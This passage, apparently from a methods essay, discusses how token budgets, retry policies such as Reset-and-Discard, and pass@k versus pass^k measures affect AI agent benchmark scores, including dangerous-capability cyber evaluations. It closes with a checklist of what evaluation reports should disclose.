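| 1 | 6 | 27.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 11 | 49.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 97.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 156.3 | 8.2 |

AISI and Irregular plotted such curves for difficult cyber challenges, AISI by tokens and Irregular by turns, and found the same fall and rise. They suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget that captures most of a model's ability without wasting tokens or turns.

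The lowest point on the curve can be a poor choice for finding out what an agent can do. In the example it is at 2 million tokens, where none of the recorded tries solved task D. With a budget of 10 million, the agent used 7.4 million tokens per success on that task. An evaluator who wants to find the limits of an agent's ability should therefore draw a separate curve for each hard task or group of similar tasks.

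The average can also hide how expensive the last few successes are. Kassianik and colleagues spent $30.43 on 117 DeepSeek v4 Flash runs when they counted spending only up to $0.80 per run, and $48.88 with the full $2.10 cap. The number of successful runs rose from 89 to 101. The cost per successful run went from $0.34 to $0.48, but each of the 12 additional successes cost about $1.54. (The paper's own figures, $1.03 and $1.45, are three times as high because they divide the cost of three runs per task by the average number of tasks solved.)

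An agent can have a low cost per success while solving few tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved task in the paper's main comparison, but it solved only 9.4% of the tasks. It refused in 106 of its 117 runs, and refusals cost almost nothing. A report of cost per success should therefore include the success rate.

If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping. With 95% confidence, the success probability after n straight failures is less than 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least a third of the total spent. A task still unsolved after $10,000 probably costs more than $3,300 per success, while one abandoned after $2 could cost less than a dollar per success.

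An evaluator can apply the same arithmetic to re-runs. In the 100-task example, re-running the 49 failures at 2 million tokens produced 11 passes for at most 98 million tokens, or 8.9 million per pass. Re-running them at 10 million produced 20 passes for at most 490 million, or 24.5 million per pass. Re-running at the old cap used fewer tokens per new pass, although the larger cap produced more passes.

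### Moving to another task after a failure

If the aim is to solve as many tasks as possible, the evaluator also has to decide when to leave a task and try a different one. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose a policy called Reset-and-Discard:

1. Put all the tasks in a queue and try the first one once.
2. If the try succeeds, remove the task. If it fails, move the task to the back of the queue.
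3. Repeat with the next task until the budget runs out or every task is solved.

Reset-and-Discard moves to another task after a failed try. When tasks differ in difficulty, this works better than staying on each task until it is solved, because a failure is evidence that a task is hard. In the 100-task example, a first try succeeds 51% of the time, a second try at a failed task 23%, and a third 11%. With 100 tries, Reset-and-Discard solves 51 tasks on average. An evaluator who stays on each task would solve only about two before reaching one of the 30 impossible tasks and using the remaining tries on it.

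Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every failed try, which they call Reset-and-Discard, is the best policy of this kind however much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all tasks were equally hard, the order would make no difference. They tested the policy on recorded answers from three models. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 63.7% of the problems in 164 tries under Reset-and-Discard, and 9.3% when it stayed on the same problem after a failed try. With five times as many tries, the figures were 88.4% and 39.8%.

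Few evaluators would keep trying an impossible task forever, so a fairer comparison is a policy of trying a task twice before moving on. That policy solved 36.4% of the problems after 164 tries. After 820 tries it had solved 87.3%, compared with 88.2% for Reset-and-Discard. Reset-and-Discard's advantage is large when the budget is too small to try every task, and it nearly disappears once each task has had several tries.

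The proof assumes that every try uses the same number of tokens, but agent runs vary in length. Suppose a second try at a failed task uses 2 million tokens and succeeds 23% of the time, while a first try at a new, longer task uses 10 million and succeeds 51% of the time. The second try averages 8.7 million tokens per success and the new task 19.6 million, so the evaluator should return to the failed task. The experiments used questions with a single answer, where a failed try leaves no unfinished work, so they don't support abandoning an agent that is still making progress.

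The policy needs a reliable way to check each answer. Meir and colleagues simulated a checker that accepted a quarter of wrong answers. Because this checker removed unsolved questions from the queue, the share of multiple-choice questions the model actually solved stopped at 63.1%, compared with 87.0% for a perfect checker after the same number of tries.

Running a benchmark once and then re-running only the failures is two rounds of Reset-and-Discard. This solves tasks efficiently, but the resulting score isn't pass@1.

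### Who can retry and who gets one chance

Whether a chance pass matters depends on how someone will use the agent. The six-task example gives very different answers for three kinds of user:

| Situation | Measure | Cap of 2 million | Cap of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check the result and try once more | pass@2 | 50% | 78% |
| Gets one run | pass@1 | 37% | 63% |
| Needs two runs to succeed, one after the other | pass^2 | 23% | 48% |

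*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k when a person can pick the best of several outputs, as in code generation, and pass^k for agents that work unattended. METR notes that raising the success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45% for users who depend on every run.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that the right measure in security evaluations depends on whether an attacker can retry from the same conditions. An attacker working on a local copy of a program can reset it after each failure and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so pass@k applies. If a live system locks accounts or blocks the attacker after a failed attempt, the attacker may have only one chance, and pass@1 is the better measure. Irregular makes a similar exception for cost per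 success, which matters less when failure would alert the defenders or close off the attack.

Wei and colleagues recommend that risk assessments increase both the number and length of runs until the success rate stops rising, and show that it has stopped rising. Both increases helped in their tests, with diminishing returns. But a curve that looks flat after ten runs can still rise later, because a task with a 1% success probability takes 100 tries on average to succeed once. Cost per success is a more practical basis for deciding when to stop, because an evaluator can compare it with what a plausible attacker could afford. Even pass@k may understate the risk, because revising the prompt after each failure worked better in Wei and colleagues' tests than repeating the original one.

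Suppose an agent fails a dangerous task with a cap of 2 million tokens, then passes with a cap of 10 million after using 1.4 million. A risk assessment should include that pass, because the agent evidently can do the task. Reporting it as an effect of the larger budget would make the attack seem more expensive than it is, by suggesting that an attacker needs runs of up to 10 million tokens when repeated runs of 2 million may be enough.

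The distinction is also useful to developers. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can already produce some solutions, but only inconsistently, and that further training might make them more frequent. They add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after training.

### What to report

AISI calls for evaluators to publish their token, turn, cost and time limits, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a tight budget. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers too rarely give the number of runs behind a pass@1. To let readers separate chance from budget effects, a report needs:

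- **Caps:** the token cap for the first runs and the re-runs, all other limits, and whether the agent knew about them. If results at a lower cap come from the logs of longer runs, the report should say so.
- **Token accounting:** whether the count includes cached input, output and reasoning. Prices change, so any cost in dollars needs a token count beside it.
- **Runs per task:** the number of runs, whether the evaluator fixed it in advance, and whether the score is pass@1, pass@k or pass^k.
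- **Stop reasons:** how many runs ended in success, a wrong answer, surrender, refusal, a cap-hit, another limit or a software fault.
- **Tokens at success:** the count for each successful run, or a success-by-tokens curve.
- **Tasks re-run:** all of them, only the failures or only the cap-hits, and how many times each.
- **Same-budget control:** how many of the same tasks passed when re-run at the old cap, or a statement that there was no control.

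For the 100-task example, "a larger budget raised the score from 51% to 71%" would be misleading. With invented figures for the stop reasons, a results section could instead say:

> We ran the agent once on each of 100 tasks, with a cap of 2 million tokens (input plus output) per run. It passed 51. Of the 49 failed runs, 30 hit the cap and 19 ended by themselves. We re-ran all 49 failed tasks once with a cap of 10 million tokens, and 20 passed, 11 of them within 2 million tokens. As a control, we also re-ran the 49 tasks at the original cap, and 11 passed, so we attribute about 9 of the 20 new passes to the larger budget (95% interval 1 to 17).

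Without the control, the last sentence could give the bounds instead: "We estimate that the larger budget raises the single-run success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, not counting sampling error."
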